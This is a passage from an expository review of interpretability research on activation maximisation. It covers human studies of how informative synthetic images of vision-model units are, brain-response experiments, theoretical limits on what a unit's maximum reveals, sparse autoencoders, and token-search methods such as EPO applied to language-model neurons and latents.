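The task may not have been sensitive enough to detect a small advantage. The patch had a fixed size and shape, so it could not cover exactly the feature that mattered. Accuracy was close to chance or just above it for most units, and it tended to be higher when the two patches differed more in their effects on the activation. The experiment shows that people gained no more causal information from synthetic images than from photographs, contrary to what supporters of synthetic images had claimed. It does not prove that synthetic images contain no causal information.

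### Larger models and datasets

Both studies used one fairly old network. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, examined whether units become easier to understand as networks and datasets grow. Larger networks could help because they have more units, so fewer units should have to respond to several features. More training data could help because it makes models' decisions more like people's, which might mean that the models use features people recognise.

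The researchers compared nine models with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, and others were first trained on 400 million images. For each model, they picked about 84 units at random and gave the task from the 2020 study to at least 63 people. Over 1,900 people gave more than 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

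With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80% for all nine models. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest. Synthetic images led to lower accuracy than photographs for every model on which the researchers tried them. The researchers did not test synthetic images on the two vision transformers because they knew of no generally accepted way to make them for those models.

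Among the other models, accuracy with synthetic images seemed to fall as the models became better classifiers. The method used to make the images may be part of the reason. Researchers had developed it mainly on GoogLeNet, and Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel adjusted only the number of steps and the diversity term for each model. The photographs are better evidence about scale because they need no tuning. A ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples gave much more helpful synthetic images than the ordinary version, but photographs were still more helpful.

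The scores also depended heavily on the choice of new images. The main experiment used the photographs with the highest and lowest activations in ImageNet. When the researchers chose slightly less extreme ones, starting at the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references and fell close to chance with synthetic images.

These three studies tested the methods and models of their time. A vision transformer with 22 billion parameters already existed at the time of the 2023 study. It had about 250 times as many parameters as the largest model in that study, but its developers had not released the weights. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel thought that testing larger models would probably not change the results. That is a reasonable guess from their data, but testing nine models of up to 89 million parameters is not enough to confirm it. Methods for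 making images have also changed since these studies, all of which used the Fourier method.

Cost also limits human studies. The researchers estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. Such studies can therefore only sample units, and their results depend on how many units they sample and how they choose them.

### Newer methods

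Fel and colleagues used the covering task to test MACO, the method that fixes the magnitudes of an image's waves. They analysed answers from 174 people in four groups. One group saw MACO images with a mask hiding unimportant areas, one saw MACO images without the mask, one saw images from the Fourier method, and one saw no images. Each person answered 57 questions, covering 19 classes in each of three networks. The units were the networks' final class scores, such as those for "peacock" and "broccoli".

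The odds of a correct answer were about 2.5 times as high with unmasked MACO images as with no images, and about twice as high with masked ones. If people without images were right 60% of the time, for example, these odds would correspond to 79% and 75%. The Fourier images gave no significant improvement over no images. Across all groups, participants found the vision transformer harder to predict than the two convolutional networks.

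This is good evidence that MACO improved on the Fourier method for class units, but weaker evidence about units inside a network. For a class unit, the synthetic image only has to reveal the name of the class. Someone who recognises broccoli in the image already knows what broccoli looks like and can see which patch covers it. A hidden unit may detect something that has no name, so the participant has to learn what it is from the images.

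A pilot study by Fel and colleagues shows how much such results depend on where the patches are placed. They first followed the 2021 design, which puts one patch where the activation stays highest. For class units, that patch often fell on the background, and people who saw no reference images were right 83% of the time. The researchers then moved the patch onto another object or another part of the same object.

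The tests of VITAL, the method that matches the activations of real images, came in two parts. In the first, Görgün and colleagues gave 58 people three tasks:

- rate from 1 to 5 how well an image fits the name of a class
- rate how well an image for an inner unit fits photograph crops that strongly activate that unit
- describe a class image in their own words, without seeing the class name

VITAL did best on all three tasks. In the last task, the researchers used a language model to measure how close each description was to the true class name. The median similarity was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods. This task is the most informative because participants got no hint of the answer. The second task favours VITAL, which builds its images for inner units to match this kind of crop. Participants did not have to predict an activation in any of the tasks.

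In the second part, Görgün and colleagues repeated the earlier covering protocol with 42 people, using four class units and nine inner units of one ResNet50. They also tested DeepInversion, an earlier method that makes images only for classes.

| Method | Correct, class units | Correct, inner units |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | – |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Fourier | 90.5% | 87.3% |

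The small number of units limits what we can conclude. The percentages for inner units fit 120, 112 and 110 correct answers out of 126, which would be 14 answers per unit for each method. VITAL's lead over MACO would then be eight answers, and a single unit with a confusing MACO image could account for all of them. For class units, the lead would be three answers out of 42. More participants would not solve this, because they would be judging the same few units. The result supports VITAL for these 13 units, but it does not show how large the advantage is across the network's thousands of channels, or whether it holds in other networks.

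The high scores are also hard to interpret because there was no group that saw no images. With the Fourier method's images, people scored 87% to 90% here, but 67% in 2021, and the MACO study found no detectable benefit from them. The questions here may have been easier, as in the pilot study, where people scored 83% with no help, so accuracies are comparable only within a study.

Neither the MACO study nor the VITAL replication included photographs as reference images. Both show progress over older synthetic images, but not whether the newer ones help people as much as photographs do. This comparison would be especially useful for VITAL, because a researcher could instead show people some of the real patches it uses to make each image of an inner unit.

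### Testing the images on brains

Neuroscientists use activation maximisation for another purpose, which is to find images that make cells or regions of a real brain respond. They cannot compute a gradient through a brain, so they first build an encoding model, which predicts the brain's response to an image. Typically they run many images through a trained vision network and record its activations f(x). They then fit weights β so that

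predicted response = β · f(x)

comes close to the responses they measured for those images. Next they search for an image with a very high predicted response, show it to an animal or a person, and measure what happens.

Bashivan and colleagues (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, did this for V4, a mid-level visual area, in macaque monkeys. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* (2024) describes a public dataset with this design. Researchers recorded from V4 in three macaques and counted the electrical spikes at each site between 70 and 170 milliseconds after an image appeared. They showed each image 31 to 51 times and averaged the counts. Some images showed objects on natural backgrounds, and others were synthetic patterns. The encoding model, built on an early image classifier called AlexNet, predicted that these patterns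 would strongly activate a site. Bashivan and colleagues reported that they could control the activity of different sites independently, though not perfectly, even when the sites responded to overlapping parts of the visual field.

Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) extended the approach to people in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. Their encoding model, fitted to scans of people watching two hours of film clips, predicted each voxel's response from about 78,000 activations in 21 layers of a vision network. They then made images for five brain regions, including ones that respond mainly to faces, bodies and scenes. To bring out what was specific to each region, they subtracted the five regions'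 average weights from each region's own before searching for images.

Two people saw images made for their own brains. In each person, four of the five regions responded most to the images made for that region. The difference was significant in three regions for one person but only in the face region for the other. In another experiment, the researchers made images from the averaged models of four people and showed the images to four others. The face region, the body region and V3, an early visual area, responded significantly more to the images made for them. These samples are small, but the second result shows that the images did not depend entirely on the quirks of one person's brain.

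Such an experiment would be pointless for an artificial unit, since one forward pass gives its exact response to any image. With a brain, the experiment tests the encoding model, because the search maximises the model's predicted response and the brain's actual response may differ. The images also look unlike the pictures that researchers used to fit the model, so the model passes a demanding check when the brain responds as predicted.

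That check doesn't depend on anyone understanding the images. If meaningless speckle made a V4 site fire strongly, the experiment would succeed, even though nobody could tell from the image what the site detects. Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity* quotes the macaque researchers as saying, "Whether you understand how the model works or not, it's already useful". Shinkle and Lescroart found facial features in the images for the face region, but wrote that their account of what the images show "remains qualitative".

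Synthesis isn't necessary for this kind of success. In *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images or synthetically generated images* (2023), researchers used an encoding model to pick the 40 photographs, out of 72,000, with the highest predicted response in a brain region, and they also made synthetic images for the same purpose. The measured responses matched the intended ones well. If a good encoding model can drive a region with photographs it merely selects, much of the success is due to the model's predictions.

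*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, a more recent study of macaques, describes images synthesised for a cell's weakest predicted response as well as its strongest, alongside a search through large sets of existing images. Experiments with artificial units have also used both extremes, and Borowski and colleagues found that people tended to predict better when they saw weakly activating images as well as strongly activating ones.

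A brain experiment could test human understanding if a person used the synthesised images to predict the brain's response. Shinkle and Lescroart found some voxels, just behind a region that responds to scenes, whose synthesised images resembled upright bodies. Anyone who saw those images could predict that photographs of bodies would activate the voxels more than photographs of furniture. The researchers called the finding new and wrote that an experiment still needed to confirm it.

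## How much does a unit's maximum say about the rest of its behaviour?

On the interval from 0 to 1, the functions x and x¹⁰ both have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1. But at x = 0.8, x gives 0.8 and x¹⁰ gives about 0.11. If these functions were two units in a network, activation maximisation would return the same input and activation for both, and a search for their weakest responses would also return identical results.

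The user studies measured how well people predict a unit's activations after seeing its images. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) asked how much even the most skilled interpreter could predict from such images.

### The best possible guarantee

They treated a unit as a function f that takes an image with pixel values between 0 and 1 and returns an activation between 0 and 1. In their analysis, visualising the unit reveals its highest and lowest activations and an input that produces each. This assumption favours activation maximisation, since a real search may stop at a local maximum, and an image prior may steer it away from the true one.

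A decoder is any rule that turns these four facts into a prediction for every possible input. It could be a formula, another network or a person's judgement. Geirhos and colleagues scored a decoder by its largest error on any input.

One very simple decoder comes with a guarantee. It ignores the images and always predicts the midpoint between the highest and lowest activations. Every activation lies between those two values, so the prediction is never wrong by more than half the range:

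|f(x) − (f_max + f_min)/2| ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2.

The main theorem is that for any decoder and any unit, there is another unit with the same visualisation on which the decoder's largest error is at least half the range, so no decoder can guarantee a smaller error. This holds if the unit could be any function. It also holds if we know that the unit is a neural network, that training has fitted it as well as possible to some set of data, or that it is monotonic, meaning that it only rises or only falls as its inputs increase.

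The proof uses two functions that share all four facts but differ almost as much as possible at some other point, such as x¹⁰ and 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰. Both increase from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, but x¹⁰ stays low for most of the way, while 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰ rises sharply at the start. At x = 0.5 they give about 0.001 and 0.999. A decoder receives the same facts for both functions, so it has to make the same prediction for both. If it predicts 0.5, it is wrong by about 0.499 each time, and any other prediction is further off for one of them. Higher powers bring the error as close to 0.5 as one likes.

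Geirhos and colleagues used functions with a similar shape made of straight pieces. A network of ReLU units can reproduce such functions exactly, so knowing that the unit is a neural network does not help. They also proved that no decoder can reliably determine whether an activation is closer to the unit's maximum or its minimum. The functions x¹⁰ and 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰ show why, since at x = 0.5 the first is almost at its minimum and the second is almost at its maximum.

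### When the maximum is enough

The theorem has a few exceptions, all very simple functions. If a unit's maximum and minimum are equal, the unit is constant. If the unit has a single input and its graph is a straight line, the two extreme points determine the line.

With two inputs, even linear units can be ambiguous. Compare

0.9x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 0.1 and 0.1x₁ − 0.9x₂ + 0.9.

Both have their minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) they give 0.9 and 0.1. This happens because each input is limited separately, which also hid the sizes of the weights in the earlier example with weights (3, 4). Geirhos and colleagues note that adding a penalty on the input could make linear units predictable.

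Another exception is a unit whose slope is known to be limited. Suppose a unit with one input, x, rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1. If its slope never exceeds 1, it must be a straight line, but if the slope can reach 2, we can again only guarantee an estimate to within half the range. This is unlikely to help with ordinary image networks, since adversarial examples show how steep they can be.

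For convex functions, whose graphs never bend downwards, Geirhos and colleagues proved only that the error can be at least a quarter of the range. The opening example indicates that convexity does not help, however. All powers of x are convex on this interval, and x and x¹⁰⁰ differ by about 0.94 near x = 0.95, so any decoder is wrong by at least 0.47 on one of them.

If simple functions are easier to predict, units that behave more linearly should be easier for people to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of GoogLeNet, using results from one of the earlier user studies. They started activation maximisation from real images and measured how sharply the gradient turned between steps. Units whose gradient turned less at the start of the search tended to be easier for people to predict, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between turning and interpretability. A different measure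 of linearity, based on how far the whole search strayed from a straight line, showed no relationship. They called the evidence preliminary.

### What a worst-case result leaves open

The theorem shows that a misleading unit can always exist, but not how often training produces one. If most trained units behaved as people expect from their images, visualisations would still be useful most of the time, even though the theorem is true.

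Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this. They point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn. Working out how common they are would require knowing which functions training tends to produce, which is a large open problem. The theorem is also compatible with the user studies, in which people with synthetic images sometimes did much better than chance. People's expectations may suit many real units, but according to the theorem, people cannot tell from the images alone whether a particular unit fits those expectations.

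A decoder's largest error could occur on an input that nobody would ever use, but using the average error instead doesn't solve the problem in general. The average gap between x¹⁰ and 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰ over the whole interval is 9/11, or about 0.82, so every decoder has an average error of at least 9/22, or about 0.41, on one of these two functions.

Researchers rarely rely on one synthetic image, and also look at the real images that activate a unit most and at sets of diverse synthetic images. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their result extends to the top real images, because two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and still differ elsewhere. With x¹⁰, for example, every input that gives an activation above 0.9 lies between about 0.99 and 1. From a hundred such inputs, we could learn almost nothing about the activation at x = 0.5. Diverse synthetic images have the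 same limitation, because each is still optimised for high activation.

Inputs with middling activations are more informative than the one that maximises the unit. A single measurement at x = 0.5 would distinguish x¹⁰ from 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰.

### What units do below their peak

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a unit's effect on a network occurs when its activation is below its peak. They set the channels of ResNet-50 to zero one at a time and recorded how this changed the network's accuracy and its loss, the measure of error that training reduces, on each photograph in the ImageNet validation set. They then ranked the photographs by how strongly they activated the channel and calculated how much of the total effect came from the highest-ranked ones.

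| Photographs that activate the channel most | Average share of the channel's effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

On average, one of the top 100 photographs mattered more than seven times as much as a typical photograph, but there are so few of them that they account for very little of what the channel does. The exact shares depend on replacing activations with zero. Using the channel's average activation instead, for example, would make photographs with average activations count for less.

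A unit's maximum is a good guide to the rest of its behaviour if the unit responds to the same kind of thing at lower activations. Oikarinen and Weng found that this varies between channels. One channel late in the network responded to birds throughout its range, although to different types of bird at different levels. Another responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. A picture of the second channel's maximum would probably show a snowy scene and no dogs.

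*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) uses such differences to describe neurons. For each concept, the method computes the mean and standard deviation of a neuron's activation on examples of that concept, then links the concept to a band of activations around the mean. The same neuron can then stand for different concepts at different activation levels. A narrower band excludes more activations caused by other concepts but also misses more examples of the concept itself.

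### Units with several triggers

Polysemantic units, like the channel that responded to cats, foxes and cars, also occur in models that process both images and text. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes one neuron that responds to doughnuts and carrots and another that responds to people and brackets. Whether a unit counts as polysemantic can depend on how one groups concepts. In the paper's example, "airplane" and "airport" could be two concepts or a single one, aviation.

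A single search usually finds only one trigger for units like these. Suppose the best picture of a cat activates a unit to 10 and the best picture of a car activates it to 9. If each picture has a single subject, the maximum is a cat, and we can't tell from it that the unit also detects cars. Further searches may find the car, but we can't know when we have found every trigger.

Some methods look for the triggers in real data instead. *DUNE* (2026) collects the image regions that activate a unit most strongly and separates them into concepts. It can find only concepts that appear among those regions, so it may miss some for a channel like the one that responds to snow at high activations and dogs at lower ones. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) draws text samples from several levels of high activation, groups those with similar meanings, and has a language model describe each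 group. This widens the search, but only within the upper part of the activation range.

The leading explanation for why a network would use one unit for unrelated things is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has units. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) describes polysemantic neurons as a consequence of this. Not every concept can have its own unit, so the network represents concepts as directions in activation space instead.

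Suppose that a layer has two units and has to represent three concepts:

- cat: (1, 0)
- car: (0, 1)
- burrito: (0.8, 0.6)

The first number is the activation of unit A and the second is that of unit B. Unit A responds to cats and, a little less strongly, to burritos. Unit B responds to cars and burritos. Both units are polysemantic, although each of the three directions has a single meaning. The activations can be ambiguous, because a picture with a faint cat and a fainter car could also produce (0.8, 0.6). If most pictures contain only one of the three objects, the network will rarely confuse them.

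Researchers train sparse autoencoders to recover such directions. A sparse autoencoder takes the list of activations **a** from a layer and rewrites it as a sum

**a** ≈ z₁**d₁** + z₂**d₂** + … + z_m**d_m**,

where **d₁** to **d_m** are learned directions, called latents, and the numbers z show how strongly each one is present. There are usually many more latents than units. Training makes the sum match the original activations while keeping most of the z values at zero, often by minimising

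‖**a** − Σᵢ zᵢ**dᵢ**‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ, with every zᵢ ≥ 0.

In the example, (0.8, 0.6) is exactly the sum of a cat with strength 0.8 and a car with strength 0.6, but a burrito with strength 1 also gives the same point. The penalty is 1.4λ for the cat and car and only λ for the burrito, so the autoencoder represents the point as a burrito. This is right if concepts rarely occur together, but wrong for a picture that contains a faint cat and car.

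Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the method to decades of work on sparse coding, and report that by mid-2024 it had extracted features from models with billions of parameters. They also list several failures: some latents never become active, some duplicate others, and retraining from a different random start can produce a different set. The latents are therefore candidate concepts, and researchers have to check what each one represents, often using automatic descriptions.

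Maximising a latent instead of a unit should help when individual units mix several concepts, but the theorem still applies because a latent's activation is also a function of the input. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* compares how often latents in an image generator are among the most active with how strongly an optimised image can activate them. The generator works in a series of steps, and one latent's strongest visualisation came from a step at which the latent was less often among the most active. We therefore cannot infer from a latent's highest activation when the network uses it most.

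### Do synthetic images take the same route as photographs?

Even if a unit has only one trigger, a synthetic image might activate it in a different way from a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on GoogLeNet, using the units in the last layer because each stands for a known class. They reasoned that if a synthetic image of a cat explains how the network recognises cats, it should also activate the earlier layers much as cat photographs do.

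For each layer, they compared the activations that two images produced, using Spearman's rank correlation. This ranks the activations for each image from highest to lowest and measures how well the two rankings agree. They then calculated

score = (V − D)/(S − D),

where S is the average correlation between photographs of the same class, D is the average between photographs of different classes, and V is the average between photographs and synthetic images of the same class. A score of 1 means that the synthetic images resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble each other. A score of 0 means that they are no more similar than photographs of unrelated things. If S were 0.5, D 0.3 and V 0.34, for example, the score would be 0.2.

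Comparing all the photographs in the validation set would have taken about 1,800 years, so the researchers chose ten classes at random, made ten synthetic images for each with the Fourier method, and compared a sample of the pairs. The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, where a synthetic cat resembled a cat photograph about as much as a photograph of a pizza or an aeroplane would. It rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same pattern.

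Some difference is expected because synthetic images often have strange colours and textures, which affect the earliest layers. Geirhos and colleagues accept that such differences would be harmless. An image that isolated the cause of a response might also leave out the sofas and lawns common in cat photographs, which would lower its score without making it a worse explanation. But these reasons don't easily explain scores near 0 in the middle layers, where units respond to parts of objects, because a good picture of a cat should at least share those parts with photographs of cats.

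The scores could also be low because the network had never seen images of this kind. To examine this, the researchers repeated the photograph comparisons with two other datasets, one of which contained only objects outside the network's 1,000 classes. Unfamiliar photographs of the same kind of object still resembled each other more than the synthetic images resembled ordinary photographs, except in the last few layers. Unfamiliar subjects are therefore not enough to explain the result, although the synthetic images may be much further from ordinary photographs than either of these datasets is.

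The check covers one network, one way of making images, and only class units. A misleading image can also pass it. Suppose all the cows in the training data stand on grass and a unit detects only the grass. A realistic picture of a cow in a field would get a high score but wrongly suggest that the unit detects cows. Geirhos and colleagues therefore regard passing as necessary but not sufficient.

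*Feature Accentuation* (2024) applied the check to a new method on the same network, using Pearson correlation and 50 classes. Standard feature visualisations did poorly again. The new method starts from a photograph x₀ and maximises

a(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖,

where h(x) is the list of activations in a fairly early layer. The penalty keeps the network's early processing of the new image close to its processing of the photograph. With a suitable λ, the altered images were even more similar to other photographs of their class than those photographs were to each other. With λ at zero, the activations moved away from natural ones, and with a large λ, similarity fell in later layers.

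This shows that an optimised image can pass the check, but the method has a built-in advantage because it starts from a photograph and its penalty directly favours natural activations in one layer. An accentuated photograph is also closer to a local explanation than to a picture of the unit's overall maximum, because it exaggerates what the unit responds to in that photograph.

Görgün and colleagues made a related comparison for VITAL, using a two-dimensional map of activations from the layer just before the class scores. For five dog breeds, the Fourier method's images collapsed onto one point away from all the photographs, while VITAL's images fell near the centre of the photographs of the correct breed. The comparison also favours VITAL because it builds its images by matching the activations of real photographs. The map covers only one late layer, so it doesn't show whether the images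 activate the rest of the network as photographs do.

All these tests assume that nobody has tampered with the model, but Geirhos and colleagues showed that a model's owner can alter its visualisations while barely changing its accuracy.

### Exploring first, confirming later

Geirhos and colleagues still advise using feature visualisation to explore a network and form hypotheses, but they recommend confirming those hypotheses by other means. They also recommend looking at real images alongside synthetic ones and running the layer-by-layer check on any new visualisation method. In the longer term, they suggest building networks with more structure, so that researchers know enough about a unit for its maximum to be informative.

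A good way to confirm a hypothesis is to turn it into predictions across the unit's whole range. If a synthetic image suggests that a unit detects fur, a researcher can collect new photographs with and without fur, including some that activate the unit only moderately, and check whether fur predicts the activations. Oikarinen and Weng automated a test of this kind. They describe a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, and one of their descriptions begins

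2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled.

A separate image-recognition model estimates how likely each concept is to be present in a new photograph, and the weighted sum of these probabilities is the unit's predicted activation. One score measures how well the predicted activations correlate with the real ones. A second measures the effect on the network of replacing the real activations with the predicted ones. On the second score, these weighted descriptions scored more than three times as high as earlier automatic descriptions, which gave each unit a single label, usually based on its strongest activations.

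## Can activation maximisation be used on language models?

Activation maximisation can change each pixel of an image by any small amount, but it cannot change text this way. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), who tried to adapt feature visualisation to language models in *What does BERT dream of?*, explain that a pixel can shift gradually from green to red, but there is no word halfway between "green" and "red".

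A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and activations have a gradient with respect to those numbers. A search can therefore adjust the embeddings to increase an activation, but it will usually end at embeddings that belong to no token. Replacing them with those of the nearest tokens can then lose most of the activation.

Suppose each embedding has two numbers between 0 and 1, and a unit computes

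max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 2).

For example, a neuron might reach its maximum activation of 1 at the point (1, 1) in a two-dimensional embedding space. If the vocabulary contains only token A at (1, 0.3) and token B at (0.6, 0.9), rounding to the nearest token picks B. B's activation is only 0.1, so rounding loses nine tenths of the maximum and misses A, which gives 0.3.

Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, measured this gap in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. For each of 924 neurons, they ran an unconstrained search using inputs one word long, and also tried every word in the vocabulary. The optimised inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, while the best real word for each neuron averaged 1.28, about 3% as much.

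The optimised inputs were also far from any word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.124 to the closest one. For comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". For 99.7% of the neurons, the closest word was not the word that activated the neuron most.

Baeumel and colleagues concluded that single neurons do not generally stand for words. But when they optimised an input for 250 to 450 neurons together, the result seemed close in meaning to a word. Another possible explanation for the low figure of 3% is that BERT never receives inputs that lie between words in normal use, so a strong response to one may be as uninformative as an image unit's response to speckle. To learn how a unit responds to text, the search has to end on real tokens.

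### Blending words

An early solution was to let the search blend words at first and then force it to choose. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, gave every word in the vocabulary a score at each position. The input at that position was an average of all the word embeddings, with weights

softmax(scores / τ).

The number τ, called the temperature, controls how evenly the weights are spread. If two words have scores of 2 and 1, their weights are 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.1, the first word has over 99.99% of the weight. The search gradually lowers the temperature so that it ends with almost all the weight on one word. The full method, called the Gumbel-softmax trick, also adds random noise to the scores.

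Poerner and colleagues tested activation maximisation on a small network trained on about 566,000 image captions. The optimised five-word texts activated neurons more strongly than the best five-word sequences in a large set of captions. One neuron gave the score for "race" as the next word. Its best sequence from the captions was about horses and produced an activation of 9.5. The optimised text mentioned both horses and motorcycles and reached 13.3.

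Activation maximisation was unreliable on BERT. Bäuerle and Wexler started from sentences that already activated a neuron strongly, but the search often ended with a lower activation. It sometimes failed even when it had to change only one word.

They found two possible reasons. In one run, "hands" would have activated the neuron most, but it had a low weight in the blend early on, and the falling temperature then ruled it out. In another case, "for" activated a neuron strongly, but the words with the most similar embeddings did not. A gradient does little to help find such a word, because the activation does not rise until the search has almost reached it.

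### Swapping one token at a time

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, avoided blends altogether. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO), always works with a prompt made of real tokens and improves it by swapping one token at a time. It maximises

L(t) = f(t) − λC(t),

where f(t) is the activation that prompt t produces, C(t) is the prompt's cross-entropy, and λ sets how much fluency counts. This has the same form as the penalised objective for images. The cross-entropy of a prompt with n tokens is

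C(t) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | the tokens before it),

where p is the probability that a language model gives to each token. If every token had a probability of 1 in 40, the cross-entropy would be log 40, or about 3.7. That is also the average for 12-token passages from the Pile, the text collection used to train the model in this study. The standard deviation is 1.1, so Thompson and colleagues treated prompts below 6 as reasonably normal text.

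Two prompts from the experiments show how λ affects the choice. The first, "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example", has an activation of 7.34 and a cross-entropy of 3.48. The second is mostly garbled, with an activation of 10.16 and a cross-entropy of 8.16. With λ = 0.1, the garbled prompt scores higher (9.34 against 6.99), and with λ = 1, the readable one does (3.86 against 2.00).

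The best value of λ differs between units, so EPO uses eight values from 0.1 to 10 and keeps one prompt for each. The user can then choose from a range of prompts, from fluent ones with lower activations to garbled ones with higher activations. A run works as follows:

1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens.
2. Run a forward and a backward pass on each prompt, and use the gradient to estimate how much each possible swap would change the objective.
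3. List the 512 most promising tokens for each position.
4. Make 32 copies of each prompt, and in each copy replace one randomly chosen token with one from the list for that position.
5. Run a forward pass on all 256 copies, and keep the best copy for each of the eight values of λ.
6. Return to step 2, and stop after 300 rounds.

The estimate in step 2 is g · (e_new − e_old), where e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the old and new tokens and g is the gradient with respect to e_old. In the toy example, the gradient at token B is (2, 1), and moving from B to A changes the embedding by (0.4, −0.6). The estimated gain is 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2, which is exactly the difference between B's activation of 0.1 and A's of 0.3. The swap therefore finds token A, which rounding missed. In a deep network the gradient changes from one token to another, so the estimate can be badly wrong, and step 5 therefore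 measures the true value for every copy.

Searches of this kind often get stuck at a local maximum, so EPO restarts every 30 rounds. It picks a value of λ at random, keeps only the best prompt for that value, and rebuilds the other seven from it. The prompts are worse immediately after a restart, but Thompson and colleagues found that about ten rounds later they were usually much better than before.

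Some local maxima remain hard to escape. For example, if an important word is split into two tokens, changing either one alone may produce nonsense, even though changing both would improve the prompt.

### The "for example" neuron

Thompson and colleagues tested EPO on Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters. Each run took about 200 seconds on one graphics processor. They studied one neuron in layer 10 in detail, running the search 60 times from different random prompts.

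Almost every prompt that raised this neuron's activation above 5 contained a phrase related to examples. The neuron responded to "for example", "i.e.", "eg" and "so if", to the Spanish word "ejemplo", and to misspellings such as "exmaple". Combinations such as "ie for example" activated it especially strongly. Few people write such combinations, so a search through ordinary text would be unlikely to find them. They also suggest that the neuron adds up evidence from several phrases.

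The highest activation varied widely between runs, from 2.4 to 10.2. Among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5, it ranged from 0 to 8.6. Many unrelated prompts activate the neuron at levels below 5, so someone who ran the search once and reached only 2.4 might never learn that the neuron responds to examples. Running all 60 searches takes more than three hours.

Thompson and colleagues compared the optimised prompts with the 64 passages that activated the neuron most in 500 million tokens from the Pile. At a cross-entropy of about 4, the prompts had activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the passages. The search could also reach much higher activations with less natural text.

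This advantage did not hold in a broader test. The researchers chose 50 random directions in each of seven layers and looked for text that moved the model's internal state along each direction. EPO did better than a search through 100 million tokens when it could use any text, but slightly worse when its prompts had to have a cross-entropy below 6. EPO's advantage can therefore depend on unnatural text, though this result does not necessarily apply to neurons, because random directions may have no clear meaning.

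High activation also does not guarantee a clear meaning. A neuron in layer 3 responded more strongly to optimised prompts than to any passage in the dataset, but the prompts that activated it most had little in common. They included numbered list items, the word "depending", and terms such as "modules" and "subsystem".

Thompson and colleagues tested which tokens in a prompt matter by trying 32 replacements at each position and recording how far the activation fell. In one prompt for a layer 2 neuron, only tokens near the end mattered, while a layer 17 neuron depended on earlier words. This check is useful because an optimised prompt can contain many tokens that have little effect.

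### Latents and published descriptions

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so later studies have applied the search to the latents of sparse autoencoders. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) built *ContextBench*, a benchmark that includes 205 latents from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They chose latents that differed in how often they are active, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to single tokens or longer passages.

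Graham and colleagues also developed two versions of EPO that can change several tokens at once. In EPO-Assist, the language model GPT-4o receives the current prompts every 50 rounds and writes new ones based on them. In EPO-Inpainting, the search pauses every 15 rounds and keeps the quarter of the tokens that activate the latent most, along with some others chosen at random. A second language model, which can fill gaps in the middle of a text, rewrites the rest. In both versions, EPO then improves the new prompts.

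The comparison included only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. Graham and colleagues chose these limits to match text written by people, and because very low values often indicate repetition. In a separate sentence-rewriting task, they found that average human ratings of fluency closely followed cross-entropy, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The upper limit is generous, since 9 is almost five standard deviations above the average for the Pile, although the Pile figures come from a different model and shorter passages.

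The benchmark compared each method with the real texts that activated a latent most, and with prompts that GPT-4o wrote after being given those texts and a published description of the latent.

| Method | Higher activation than dataset examples | Higher activation than GPT-4o's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| EPO | 95% of latents | 97% |
| EPO-Assist | 95% | 99% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 97% | 99% |
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient | 69% | 82% |

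EPO is based on an earlier method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which works like EPO but with a single prompt and no fluency term. Most of GCG's prompts fell outside the permitted range.

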